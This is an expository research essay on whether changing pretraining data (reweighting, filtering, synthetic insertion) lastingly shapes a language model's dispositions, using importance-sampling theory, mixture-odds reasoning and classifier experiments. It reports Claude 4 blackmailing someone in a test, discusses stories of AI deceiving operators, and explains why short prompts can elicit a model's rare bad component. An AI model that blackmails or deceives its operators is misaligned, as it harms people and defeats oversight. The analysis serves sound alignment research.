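# Does Reweighting Pretraining Data Change a Language Model's Dispositions or Only Its Surface Statistics?

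## How pretraining data can be changed, and what would count as a lasting effect

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it in stages. The first stage, pretraining, uses far more text than all the others combined, with trillions of words from web pages, scientific papers, books and computer code. Developers can change this text by giving some sources more weight, leaving others out, or adding documents written by another model. Each of these methods changes what the finished model predicts well. It is much less clear whether they change how the model tends to behave in situations unlike the altered text, or whether any such change lasts through the later stages of training.

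### From next-token prediction to an assistant

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers inside it) to raise p, the probability of the token that did come next, and so lower the loss, −log p. A p of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a p of 0.1 gives about 2.3.

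This rule doesn't address honesty or helpfulness, but predicting text well takes more than word counts. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a model continuing a web forum thread has to simulate the people in it, including their goals, writing styles and dispositions. Pretraining produces a base model that can continue text in any of those voices, and later stages of training select the voice of an assistant.

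Two recent projects published their full training recipes, including the size of each stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models from the Allen Institute for AI, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that runs on AMD chips.

| Stage | Training material | Olmo 3 (7B, reasoning version) | Instella-MoE (16B) |
|---|---|---|---|
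| Pretraining | Web pages, papers, code, mathematics | 5.9 trillion tokens | 7.1 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | Selected and machine-written documents | 100 billion tokens | about 100 billion tokens |
| Long-context extension | Long documents mixed with shorter ones | 50 billion tokens | about 214 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with example answers | 45.4 billion tokens | about 2.9 million examples |
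| Preference training (DPO) | Pairs of better and worse answers | 150,000 pairs | 150,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's own answers, with scores | about 105,000 prompts, 1,400 steps | 29,800 prompts, 1,400 steps |

Midtraining continues next-token prediction on a smaller, more carefully selected set of documents. The term has no agreed definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies it to any phase between pretraining and post-training, which would include long-context extension. *OctoThinker* (2025) reportedly traces the term to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024. Sizes vary widely. The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists 20 billion tokens for the MiniCPM model, while *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives 1 trillion for a comparable stage. Midtraining can also overlap with post-training. Ettinger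 and colleagues, for example, included about 6 billion tokens of instructions with answers in midtraining. A "base model" may therefore already have been trained on plenty of assistant-like text.

Post-training covers everything after that. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same loss to example answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the usual method, raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, comparing both probabilities with those from a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The developer decides what counts as better. For the Olmo 3 reasoning models, Ettinger and colleagues took the better answer from a large model and the worse one from a much smaller model of the same family, so the pairs mostly teach reasoning quality. In reinforcement learning, the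 model writes several answers to each prompt (eight, in both projects), a checker or a judging model scores them, and training raises the probability of answers that score above their group's average.

### Why the pretraining prior might matter

Post-training cannot cover every situation a model will meet. Ettinger and colleagues class about 90,000 of the 2.27 million prompts in the 7B reasoning model's fine-tuning data, or about 4 per cent, as safety prompts. Most of the rest are mathematics, code and instruction following. The later reinforcement learning covers mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. When no post-training example bears on a situation, one plausible source of the model's behaviour is the pretraining prior, the spread of behaviours it falls back on.

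Anthropic reached this explanation for a failure of its own models. In a test scenario, Claude 4 blackmailed someone when given the chance. Anthropic considered whether its behavioural training had accidentally encouraged this, or whether some other part of training had generalised badly. It concluded that the blackmail happened largely because safety training had gaps, in which the model was "reverting to its pretraining prior".

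*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also argues that tendencies from pretraining may be hard to overwrite because that stage typically accounts for most of a model's compute and data. The sizes in the table support the premise, since fine-tuning used less than 1 per cent as many tokens as pretraining in Olmo 3. The conclusion is less certain, because token counts alone can't settle how hard those tendencies are to overwrite. Later stages are small, but they come last and can target the behaviour in question directly. However, they also change the parameters more gently. The peak learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was 300 times lower in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning than in its pretraining, and several thousand times lower in preference training.

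A developer who has found a gap can write post-training examples for it, and repeating post-training takes less time than repeating pretraining. For the 32B version of Olmo 3, post-training took about 9 days, compared with 47 for everything before it. Changing pretraining data is therefore useful mainly for gaps that nobody has found yet.

### Reweighting, filtering and synthetic insertion

Training minimises the sum of w × ℓ over all documents in the corpus, where ℓ is the model's loss on a document and w is that document's weight. In the simplest setup, every w is 1. Reweighting raises or lowers some of the weights, either by multiplying a document's loss or by sampling the document more or less often. Filtering sets the weights of the excluded documents to zero. Synthetic insertion keeps the existing weights and adds new documents to the sum.

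Take a corpus of ten documents of equal length: six web pages, three book chapters and one file of code. One of the web pages is a story about an AI system that deceives its operators. A developer could triple the weight of the code, delete the story, or add two machine-written stories in which an AI system reports its own mistake.

| | Web pages | Books | Code | Synthetic | The deception story alone |
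|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original corpus | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Code reweighted to 3 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Deception story filtered out | 55.6% | 33.3% | 11.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Two stories inserted | 50% | 25% | 8.3% | 16.7% | 8.3% |

The sources' shares of the training data must add up to 100%, so each intervention also changes shares it wasn't meant to change. Tripling the code reduced the deception story's share exactly as much as adding two stories about honest systems did. If the model trained on the new stories then behaves better, the cause may be the stories themselves or the deception story's smaller share. To find out which, researchers need a control model trained with the same amount of neutral text in place of the new documents.

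The interventions also differ in what they can change. Reweighting shifts emphasis among existing documents, and a ratio called an importance weight is one principled way to choose the shift. Filtering can remove a document but leave other pages that allude to its subject. Insertion can add text that hardly anyone has written. One example in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) is a film outline in which an AI monitor called Astra reviews code from a companion system and chooses transparency over deception.

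Developers already do all of this on a large scale, mainly to improve capabilities. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion web documents. They removed about 85 per cent of them using rules about length, symbols, repetition, language and other features, then removed duplicates, which left 9.7 billion, under 4 per cent of the original number. They repeated code to raise it from 137 billion tokens in the pool to 409 billion in the final mix, and cut general web text from 8.14 trillion to 4.51 trillion. They also weighted the web text by quality; one example curve drops the bottom 40 per cent and includes the top 5 per cent seven times. In midtraining, sources that they label synthetic make up more than half of the tokens. They chose the source and topic weights by how well small trial models predicted the answers to benchmark questions, which barely measures honesty or restraint.

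### Knowledge, style and dispositions

Changing pretraining data could have a lasting effect on at least three things: a model's knowledge, its style and its dispositions. Knowledge is what a model can state or use, such as a date, a chemical route or the plot of a novel. Style is the form of its output, such as tone, length, layout and stock phrases. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way that shows in situations unlike those in the training text, such as a tendency to admit an error when hiding it would be easier. Philosophers use the word in a similar way. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a dispositionalist view on which believing or desiring something means having suitable dispositions across a range of actual and possible circumstances. Because that range includes possible circumstances, a disposition covers cases that no test has yet included.

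A result about a model's knowledge, behavior or self-descriptions need not carry over to the other two. A model can have detailed knowledge of how blackmail works and never attempt it. Filtering out that knowledge would limit what the model can do, but would not settle how it would use the knowledge it still has. Asking the model how it would behave is not enough either, because *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' descriptions of themselves mostly reflect how AI assistants behave in general.

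Style is easy to mistake for a disposition, because a reply can begin by expressing a moral concern and then comply anyway. Style can also distort measurements of what a model has learned. Ettinger and colleagues faced this problem when they wanted to measure how well a base model predicts real chat transcripts without rewarding it for sounding like a chatbot. They briefly fine-tuned a small model on a little chat data, then excluded the tokens whose probability jumped, reasoning that such a short training run teaches format and little new knowledge. There is no comparably simple way to remove style from a test of honesty.

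Knowledge about AI systems and the model's own dispositions are not fully separate. Marks and colleagues hold that a model learns to simulate many characters and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, a document that describes how AI assistants behave is evidence about that character, and knowledge about AI systems can become a disposition of the assistant. Much of the hope for inserting synthetic documents depends on this step. A model could learn what such documents say without acting on it, so quizzing it on their content cannot settle the question.

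### Three tests for a lasting effect

A change in surface statistics, unlike a change in disposition, alters how often the model produces certain words, formats and answers, and does so only on inputs close to the training text. Three questions distinguish the two in every case that follows.

1. Does the effect appear on inputs unlike the changed text?
2. Does it survive further training, and of what kind and amount?
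3. Does it hold when later data pulls the other way?

A puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke shows why the question about unlike inputs comes first. Someone who has only ever added small numbers may be following the rule "plus", or a rule called "quus" that gives the same answers for every sum they have done but different answers beyond those. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies the puzzle to language models and concludes that dispositions or probability distributions give no reason to expect the right extension beyond the domain on which they formed. A model that picks the honest option in questions about fictional AI monitors might have become more honest in general, or only more honest about fictional AI monitors, and only tests on very different inputs can distinguish the two. OpenAI ordered its evaluations roughly by their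 distance from the training documents, starting with the multiple-choice questions used to generate those documents, then moving to questions from an AI safety textbook, open conversation, and tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

Testing whether an effect survives further training also requires a control model. In a hypothetical example, a model trained with the added stories reports its own errors 70 per cent of the time, and a control model does so 50 per cent of the time. After the same post-training, the rates are 92 and 90 per cent. Post-training may have erased the effect, or it may have taught both models the behaviour so thoroughly that the test can no longer show a difference. In the second case, the gap could remain in situations that post-training didn't cover, which are the ones that motivated the intervention. The kind of training matters as much as the amount. If an effect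 on honesty survives a thousand steps of reinforcement learning on algebra, that is weak evidence of durability, because nothing in the algebra rewarded dishonesty. Calling an effect "durable" therefore means little without specifying the type of training it survived, such as benign fine-tuning on ordinary data or reinforcement learning on code, and the number of examples or steps.

A harsher test is to train the model on opposing data, which rewards the behaviour that the pretraining change was meant to discourage. This can happen by accident, as when a flawed checker gives full marks for a faked result, or on purpose, as in adversarial fine-tuning that aims to undo a safeguard. Enough of this training can probably reverse almost any behaviour, so it would be unreasonable to require a disposition to withstand any amount of it. A more useful measure is how many opposing examples it takes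 to reverse the altered model's behaviour, compared with the control. If the control's behaviour reverses after 200 examples and the altered model's after 220, the pretraining change added very little resistance. If the altered model's behaviour reversed only after 2,000, the change would be useful to a developer, at least against accidents, though someone with the model's parameters could still easily train it on that many examples.

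## What statistical theory promises when data are reweighted

When a survey reaches too few young people, pollsters count each young respondent more heavily so that the sample represents the whole population. Statisticians have worked out when this kind of correction changes the conclusion and how much it reduces the effective sample size. Much of their theory applies to pretraining. If we add the assumption that each piece of text comes from a hidden source, the theory also gives definite predictions about which effects of reweighting should survive later training.

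### Averages under a different distribution

Suppose a developer has documents that follow a training distribution q, and wants the average of some quantity f under a target distribution p. The quantity could be a model's loss on each document. Importance sampling multiplies each document's value by its importance weight, w(x) = p(x)/q(x), and then averages as usual. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, give the derivation, which takes one line:

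E_q[w(x) f(x)] = Σ q(x) · (p(x)/q(x)) · f(x) = Σ p(x) f(x) = E_p[f(x)]

The sums run over all possible documents, and E_q and E_p are averages under q and p. Because q cancels, the estimate is unbiased, which means it is right on average over many repeated samples, however small each sample is.

Any single sample can still be far off. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give the variance of an estimate from n documents as

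(1/n) × (E_q[w(x)² f(x)²] − E_p[f(x)]²)

The error depends on the squared weights, so a few large ones can dominate it. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) therefore uses the second moment of the weights, E_q[w²], which equals 1 when p and q are identical and grows as they become more different. Since the weights always average 1, their variance is the second moment minus 1. Dividing n by the second moment gives the effective sample size, which is roughly how many documents drawn from the target would give the same precision.

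Suppose one source supplies 1 per cent of a million documents, and the developer wants it to count for 50 per cent. Each of its documents gets a weight of 0.50/0.01 = 50, and every other document gets 0.50/0.99, or about 0.505. The second moment of the weights is 0.01 × 50² + 0.99 × 0.505², or about 25.25. Dividing a million by this gives an effective sample size of about 39,600. It is so small because half of the total weight falls on only 10,000 documents. Sampling those documents more often instead of weighting them doesn't avoid the problem, because the extra copies add no new information.

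The effective sample size is a rule of thumb. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) traces it to work by Kong in the early 1990s and warns that the approximation ignores f, the function being averaged, which can cause substantial error. In the example, reweighting doesn't reduce precision for a developer who only wants the average loss on documents outside the rare source, because those 990,000 documents all have the same weight.

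### What a reweighting costs in data

Cortes and colleagues ran a small simulation to show how badly importance weighting can fail. They trained a classifier on importance-weighted points from a distribution 0.3 times as wide as the target. After 5,000 training points, its error was still close to 50 per cent, no better than guessing. With a training distribution 0.75 times as wide, the classifier learned quickly. The narrow distribution rarely produces points far from its centre, and the few it does produce get enormous weights. For bell curves like these, the second moment of the weights is finite only if the training distribution is more than about 0.71 times as wide as the target.

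The same authors prove a bound for weights that never exceed some ceiling M. For one fixed model whose loss lies between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

target loss ≤ weighted training loss + 2M log(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2 E_q[w²] log(1/δ)/n)

In the million-document example, the two added terms come to about 0.012 at 95 per cent confidence. Without weighting they would come to about 0.0025, so the weights make the margin of error about five times as wide. Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound that depends on the second moment in much the same way, so the wider margin isn't just the result of a loose proof.

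In *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012), the statistician Cosma Shalizi calls the assumption that the weights have an upper limit "so incredibly restrictive as to be useless". The weights have no limit even for two bell curves of equal width whose centres are only 0.05 apart. The error can still be bounded if the weights have a finite second moment, but the bound shrinks more slowly as the sample grows. The objection matters less for mixture weights, because when a developer only changes the shares of fixed sources, no document's weight can exceed the largest ratio of a source's new share to its old one.

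A more serious difficulty for language models is that training chooses one model out of a vast number. The bound has to cover all of them, so log(1/δ) becomes log(number of possible models) + log(1/δ). A network with 7 billion 16-bit parameters has 2^(112 billion) possible settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 78 billion. With a million documents, the margin of error far exceeds 1, the largest possible loss. The bound therefore guarantees nothing about a large network, though it shows why large weights on the data increase the margin of error.

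Chatterjee and Diaconis instead measure the distance between the two distributions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log w(x) over documents from the target and is zero only when the distributions match. They prove that importance sampling needs roughly exp(KL) samples, provided that log w(x) is usually close to its average. Somewhat more samples are enough for any f of moderate size, but fewer fail for at least some f. Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Importance Sampling*, describe the requirement as exponential in the KL divergence but linear in the chi-squared divergence, which is the second moment minus 1. The second moment is never smaller than exp(KL), so using it to choose the sample size is safe but sometimes calls for more samples than necessary.

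For the source raised from 1 to 50 per cent, exp(KL) is about 5. This figure is rough because the weights take just two values, so log w(x) is not close to its average. When a difference repeats along a document, the number of documents needed grows exponentially with length, because the KL divergences of successive tokens add up. If the target makes each token about 1 per cent likelier than the training text does, the divergence is 0.01 per token. Over a document of 2,000 tokens the total is 20, and exp(20) is about 485 million documents. Reweighting ordinary web pages is therefore a hopeless way to imitate a very different kind of document, even if the two kinds differ only slightly at each word.

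An estimate of a rare behaviour's probability is useful only if its error is small relative to that probability. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the relevant divergence in this case is between the sampling distribution and the target restricted to the rare event. For plain sampling, this means about 1/p samples for an event of probability p, so measuring something that happens in one document in a million takes at least on the order of a million documents. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) has since closed the gap between their upper and lower bounds with a single necessary and sufficient condition.

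All of these results assume shared support, meaning that the training distribution gives some probability to every document that the target distribution does. Otherwise, computing the weight would require dividing by zero. A developer can upweight pages about an AI system that reports its own mistakes only if the corpus contains such pages. Synthetic insertion can add missing documents, which expands the support. Filtering shrinks the support, so the remaining data no longer determine the right prediction for contexts that appeared only in the removed documents. The model's predictions there depend on how it generalises.

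### When weights change the best model

The results so far concern estimating a loss accurately. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) gives the standard answer to a separate question, whether weights change which model has the lowest loss. In covariate shift, the inputs x occur with different frequencies in training and in use, but the probability of each output y given x stays the same. For a language model, x is the context and y is the next token.

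Whether reweighting the data changes the best parameter setting depends on whether the model is well specified, meaning that some setting, θ*, gives exactly the true probabilities. If it is, reweighting contexts does not move the optimum, as Tian (2024) proves in *Lecture 3*. For any context x and any other setting θ, the expected loss under θ exceeds that under θ* by the KL divergence between the two predictions, which is never negative. So θ* minimizes the expected loss in each context, and therefore also minimizes any sum of those losses with positive weights.

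A misspecified model must make errors somewhere, and the weights determine where. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the example of a straight line fitted to data from a higher-order polynomial. If the data are y = x² at the points 0, 1 and 2, and nearly all the weight is on 0 and 1, the best line is close to y = x. If nearly all the weight is on 1 and 2, the best line is close to y = 3x − 2, which gives −2 at x = 0, where the true value is 0. A quadratic fitted to the same data passes through all three points for any positive weights.

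Shimodaira proved that, with unlimited data, the density ratio p(x)/q(x) is the best weight for a misspecified model, while equal weights are best for a well-specified one. In the well-specified case, importance weights make the estimate noisier without changing the value it converges to. For moderate samples, the best weights lie between equal weights and the full density ratio. Kimura and Hino describe one compromise, which is to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1. Taking square roots in the earlier example would give the rare source a share of about 9 per cent instead of 50, and raise the effective sample size from 39,600 to about 600,000.

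*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to finite samples. Shimodaira had compared equal weights only with other weighting schemes, but Ge and colleagues proved that, for well-specified models that meet certain regularity conditions, no method beats ordinary unweighted training by more than a constant factor. They also constructed misspecified cases in which unweighted training converges to the wrong answer and weighted training to the right one.

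The error rate depends on the training data as well as the target distribution, so the composition of the data matters even when it doesn't change which model is optimal. In one example, linear regression with 100 inputs, shifting the average target input by a distance of 10 doubles the error bound for a given number of samples. Similarly, a corpus with very little code will produce a model that predicts code poorly because it has seen too few examples. Adding code can then improve the model's knowledge without changing its dispositions.

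*Reweighting Improves Conditional Risk Bounds* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that weights based on how noisy each example is can lower the error bound in the less noisy regions, even when the training and target distributions are the same. These weights correct for the reliability of examples rather than for a change of target.

Ge and colleagues argue that modern networks are large and flexible enough to be approximately well specified. If so, changing mixture weights should barely affect a fully trained language model. This is a reasonable starting point, but their proofs require a single best parameter setting and enough data to find it. Large networks have many parameter settings that give the same predictions, and their training data contains too little text from rare contexts for them to learn those contexts exactly. Reweighting text also often isn't covariate shift, and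 in those cases the conclusion wouldn't apply even to a perfect learner.

### When the source is hidden

Consider a corpus with two sources, A and B. Their mixture weights are π_A and π_B, and P_A and P_B are the probabilities of text within each source. The ideal model of this corpus predicts the next token y after a context x by dividing the probability of x followed by y by the probability of x:

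P(y | x) = (π_A P_A(x, y) + π_B P_B(x, y)) / (π_A P_A(x) + π_B P_B(x))

Rearranging gives a weighted average of what each source would predict:

P(y | x) = P(A | x) × P_A(y | x) + P(B | x) × P_B(y | x)

Here P(A | x) is the probability that the context came from A. The odds of A against B are

P(A | x) / P(B | x) = (π_A / π_B) × (P_A(x) / P_B(x))

The mixture weights set the prior odds that a text comes from source A rather than source B. Multiplying these odds by the ratio of the context's probability under A to its probability under B gives the posterior odds. If the context reveals its source, as several hundred lines of Python usually do, one source has a posterior probability of practically 1 and the mixture weights have almost no effect. Doubling the share of code therefore leaves the ideal prediction inside such a file practically unchanged, as in Shimodaira's well-specified case.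 If the context is ambiguous, the source is a hidden variable, and changing the mixture weights changes the correct probability of the next token given the context. Covariate shift rules out such a change by definition.

Suppose A consists of stories in which an AI system deceives its operators, and B is everything else. The developer either halves A's share from 2 per cent to 1 per cent or runs a filter that removes 99 per cent of the stories. The table gives the resulting probability that a prompt came from A.

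| How much likelier the prompt is under A than under B | A has a 2% share | A has a 1% share | Filter removes 99% of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 2% | 1% | 0.02% |
| 10 times | 17% | 9% | 0.2% |
| 100 times | 67% | 50% | 2% |
| 1,000 times | 95% | 91% | 17% |
| 10,000 times | 99.5% | 99.0% | 67% |

Halving A's share from 2 to 1 per cent halves its influence on a neutral prompt. On a prompt 1,000 times more likely under A than under other text, the odds of A fall from about 20 to 1 to about 10 to 1, so its probability falls only from about 95 to about 91 per cent. If the stories continue with deception 60 per cent of the time and other text does so 1 per cent of the time, the chance of deception falls from 2.2 to 1.6 per cent on the neutral prompt and from 57 to 55 per cent on the suggestive one.

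If each token of the prompt is just 10 per cent more likely under A, about 73 tokens are enough to build up a factor of 1,000, and seven or eight more cancel the effect of halving A's share. The 99 per cent filter has a much larger effect, but a prompt that is another 100 times more likely under A cancels that too. A developer who tests only neutral prompts would see a large improvement from either intervention and could easily overestimate how well it will hold up in a long conversation that resembles one of the stories.

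### What later training does to the odds

The same formula describes later training, if one assumes that the model treats each new example as further evidence about which source it should imitate. After a set of fine-tuning examples,

new odds of A against B = old odds × (probability of the examples under A / probability of the examples under B)

When A and B make an example equally likely, its factor is 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged. This is true even of a million worked algebra problems, if both sources would continue them in the same way. Any effect the mixture weights had on the model's behaviour in ambiguous situations therefore remains.

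Fine-tuning examples on which the sources conflict do change the odds, and their factors multiply. If each one is 9 times likelier under B, five of them divide the odds of A by 59,049. Their proportion in the fine-tuning data doesn't matter. If 2 per cent of 10,000 examples conflict, the whole change in the odds comes from those 200. A single example that is twice as likely under B has about the same effect as halving A's share of the pretraining corpus.

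However, conflicting examples don't erase the difference between two models. Suppose one developer trains with a 2 per cent share of A, another with 1 per cent, and both then use the same five examples. The odds of A remain about twice as high in the first model, but both are now so low that no ordinary test would detect the difference. A prompt about 3 million times more likely under A would raise the probability of A to about one half in the first model and one third in the second. An effect can therefore remain in a model even when a benchmark no longer detects it, as in the hypothetical honesty scores of 92 and 90 per cent.

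The formula also estimates how much resistance a changed mixture can provide. Suppose each opposing example multiplies the odds of bad behaviour by 1.05, and a control model's behaviour reverses after 200 of them. Halving the initial odds of bad behaviour adds only about 14 examples, and dividing them by 100 adds about 94. For the reversal to take 2,000 examples, the altered model's initial odds would have to be lower by a factor of about 10^38. Because the number of added examples grows with the logarithm of the reduction factor, changing the shares of existing text should delay a reversal but will rarely prevent one.

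### Where real networks depart from this picture

The order of training examples would not affect a model that calculated the odds between fixed sources exactly, but no real network does this. Gradient training depends on the order of the examples and on the learning rate. Its later stages can also overwrite earlier ones, which could make a pretraining effect weaker than the formula predicts.

Networks also use the same parameters for many tasks. Fine-tuning on algebra can shift the odds between honest and deceptive continuations, even though it contains no evidence about either, because it changes parameters that both depend on. Later training can also change how the model continues text from A, whereas the formula allows only the odds of A to change. Shared parameters can also help developers. A document about an AI system that admits a coding error might affect how the model handles a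 medical question, which could happen in a strict mixture model only if some source linked the two.

Weights in the loss can also have less effect than the theory predicts. Byrd and Lipton found that their effect fades as training continues in networks that can classify every training example correctly. Pretraining is quite different, since a large model sees most documents only a few times and never predicts them perfectly, but the finding is still a reason not to assume that a weight will have its full effect on the finished model.

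The most important gap is probably the one already noted in discussing shared support. The odds depend on how likely a prompt is under each source, but many prompts given to an AI agent resemble nothing in any source. Both probabilities are then close to zero, and the corpus gives little guidance on their ratio. The network has to extrapolate, and the formula does not determine whether it will treat an unfamiliar situation as more like the deception stories or more like everything else.

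### Prompts that bring back a rare component

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, a developer cannot make a model's bad component so rare that no prompt could bring it back. They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture, α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊, where P₋ is the bad component and P₊ is the good one. They suggest that one way to get such a mixture is to treat the sources of the training data as hidden variables. They score every sentence for some behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good).

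The theorem needs three assumptions. The weight α must be above zero, however small. The bad component must have an average score of at most γ, a negative number, after every possible prompt. And P₋ must remain distinguishable from P₊: as a text sampled from P₋ grows, the KL divergence between their predictions for the next sentence must on average stay above some fixed number β. Then, for any small margin ε, there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

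(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β

The proof uses the same odds as before. Each sentence sampled from P₋ multiplies the odds of the bad component by about e^β on average, so the prompt length needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Wolf and colleagues estimate from experiments with Llama models that log(1/α) is 18 to 30 and β is 5 to 20. With ε = 0.1, the prompt would need roughly one to seven sentences. Making the bad component a million times rarer would add fewer than three sentences.

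They also tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B chat, which Meta had already trained to behave well. The true P₋ isn't accessible, so they fine-tuned a copy of the model to display the bad side of a trait, such as agreeableness, and sampled prompts from that copy. The original model's behaviour deteriorated over about three sentences of prompt, close to what their fitted values predicted. They repeated the experiment on the base model and found a β about five times smaller. From this they conjectured that preference-based post-training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

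The theorem's mixture assumption is very weak, because any distribution can be split into two parts, but its other conditions are much stronger. One component must behave badly after every possible prompt, and few real sources of text would do that. Distinguishability can fail too, since two components may come to predict the same text once the prompt is long enough. The theorem also covers only the next sentence, and a model might behave well again in the one after that. Wolf and colleagues show that in conversation, a model's own well-behaved replies count as evidence for P₊, and the user must supply more text to overcome them.

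The theorem does not apply when α is exactly zero. If a developer filtered every trace of a behaviour out of a corpus, an ideal model of that corpus would have an α of zero. A real network's α might still be above zero, because the network can combine what it has learned about lying, computers and getting caught from pages that never mention a deceptive AI.

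## Classifiers in which the effect of the weights faded

Byrd and Lipton ran the best-known experiments on weights that stop mattering. They trained a small image-recognition network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each from CIFAR-10, a standard collection. They scaled down the loss on one class by a fixed factor and compared 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. For each weighting, they trained nine copies of the network from different random starting points, each for 1,000 epochs, or passes over the photographs.

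Early in training, the networks gave the more heavily weighted label to far more images. By the end, the weights had no clear relation to the share of test images that a network labelled "dog". The same was true of images from CIFAR-10's eight other classes, such as ships and frogs, and of random noise, which nearly every network ended up labelling "cat". The weights had briefly made the networks favour one answer in general, even on inputs very unlike the training images, but more of the same training removed this tendency.

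The networks also came to agree on individual images. Each weighting had nine copies with different starting points, and their majority vote set its label for each test image. On average, 82 per cent of the 17 weightings gave an image the same label. Among copies of the same weighting, the figure was 78 per cent. The vote removes some random variation from the higher figure, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Even so, the weighting had very little effect on the labels, although the relative weight of the classes varied by a factor of 65,536.

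Byrd and Lipton found the same pattern in text when they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. But the models with the most extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle, and developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. The networks in the image experiments also began to converge only long after they had classified every training image correctly. A developer who stops training at the usual point would therefore still see an effect from the weights.

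Two common training techniques preserved part of the effect: L2 regularisation, which keeps a network's parameters small by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of their squares, and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. Byrd and Lipton could not say exactly why batch normalisation helped. Dropout, which switches off a random half of a layer's units at each step, made no difference.

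Removing examples had a lasting effect, unlike down-weighting them. When Byrd and Lipton deleted part of one class, the trained networks favoured the other class on every kind of test image, and weighting the loss to compensate did not correct this. In importance-sampling theory, deleting nine-tenths of the dog images at random gives the same loss on average as giving every dog image a weight of one-tenth. The two methods had very different effects on these networks, which matters for any comparison between filtering and reweighting.

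*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) repeated the cat-and-dog experiment with 500 epochs, three copies per weighting and weights from 128:1 to 1:128. The results for the different weightings converged at about epoch 230. L2 regularisation again restored some of the effect and dropout did not, but L2 regularisation made no difference when the classes were unequal in size. Vo also tried to test covariate shift by merging cats with dogs and cars with trucks, but every method scored about 50 per cent on the test images, no better than guessing, so this test can't show whether weights help.

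### Why the boundary stops depending on the weights

Byrd and Lipton took their hypothesis from a theorem about much simpler models. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) studied linear classifiers, which multiply each feature of an input by a parameter and add up the results. They assumed that the data are separable, meaning that some setting of the parameters classifies every training example correctly.

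Let m be the classifier's score in favour of the correct label. The cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^−m), which is close to e^−m when m is large and never reaches zero. After the classifier has separated the data, doubling all its parameters doubles every score and lowers the loss, so gradient descent increases the parameters without limit. As the scores grow, the examples nearest the boundary come to dominate each step. An example with a score of 10 has about 22,000 times as much influence on the next step as one with a score of 20. Soudry and colleagues proved that the boundary therefore approaches the maximum-margin separator, which is as far as possible from the nearest training examples and whose position depends only on where those examples lie.

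Multiplying an example's loss, e^−m, by a weight c gives c × e^−m = e^−(m − log c), which is the same as lowering its score m by log c. For a weight of 256, the score drops by about 5.5. Because this shift is fixed, it has a large effect when scores are around 5 but almost none when they are in the hundreds.

In a one-dimensional example, all the dogs lie at +1, all the cats lie at −1, and the score for "dog" is ax + b, so the boundary is at −b/a. If dogs have a weight of 256, the total loss is roughly 256e^−(a+b) + e^−(a−b). For any slope a, this is lowest when b is half of log 256, or about 2.8. The boundary is then at −0.55 with a slope of 5, which is closer to the cats, and at −0.28 with a slope of 10. It approaches the midpoint as the slope increases. But the slope grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so reaching a slope of 10 takes about 150 times as many steps as reaching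 5.

This also explains the results on regularisation. An L2 penalty stops the slope from growing, so the boundary stays off-centre, whereas dropout doesn't limit the size of the parameters. The slope's slow growth is a reason for caution about the theorem. Soudry and colleagues show that the distance from the maximum-margin direction usually shrinks in proportion to 1/log t after t steps, so halving the distance reached after 1,000 steps takes about a million steps. The theorem also covers only plain gradient descent. The popular Adam optimiser can converge to a different boundary, though Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of the weights faded with Adam too.

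Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, extended the analysis to weighted losses. For separable data and a linear model, they bound the distance from the maximum-margin direction by a constant times

(log n + KL(p*‖w) + M) / (γ* log t)

Here n is the number of examples, w is the list of weights, scaled to add to 1, and M is a limit on how extreme the weights can be. The list p* gives each example's share in determining the maximum-margin boundary, and γ* is the margin. The weights appear only in the numerator, so they can change how fast training approaches the boundary but not the boundary itself. Putting more weight on the examples closest to the boundary makes training approach it faster.

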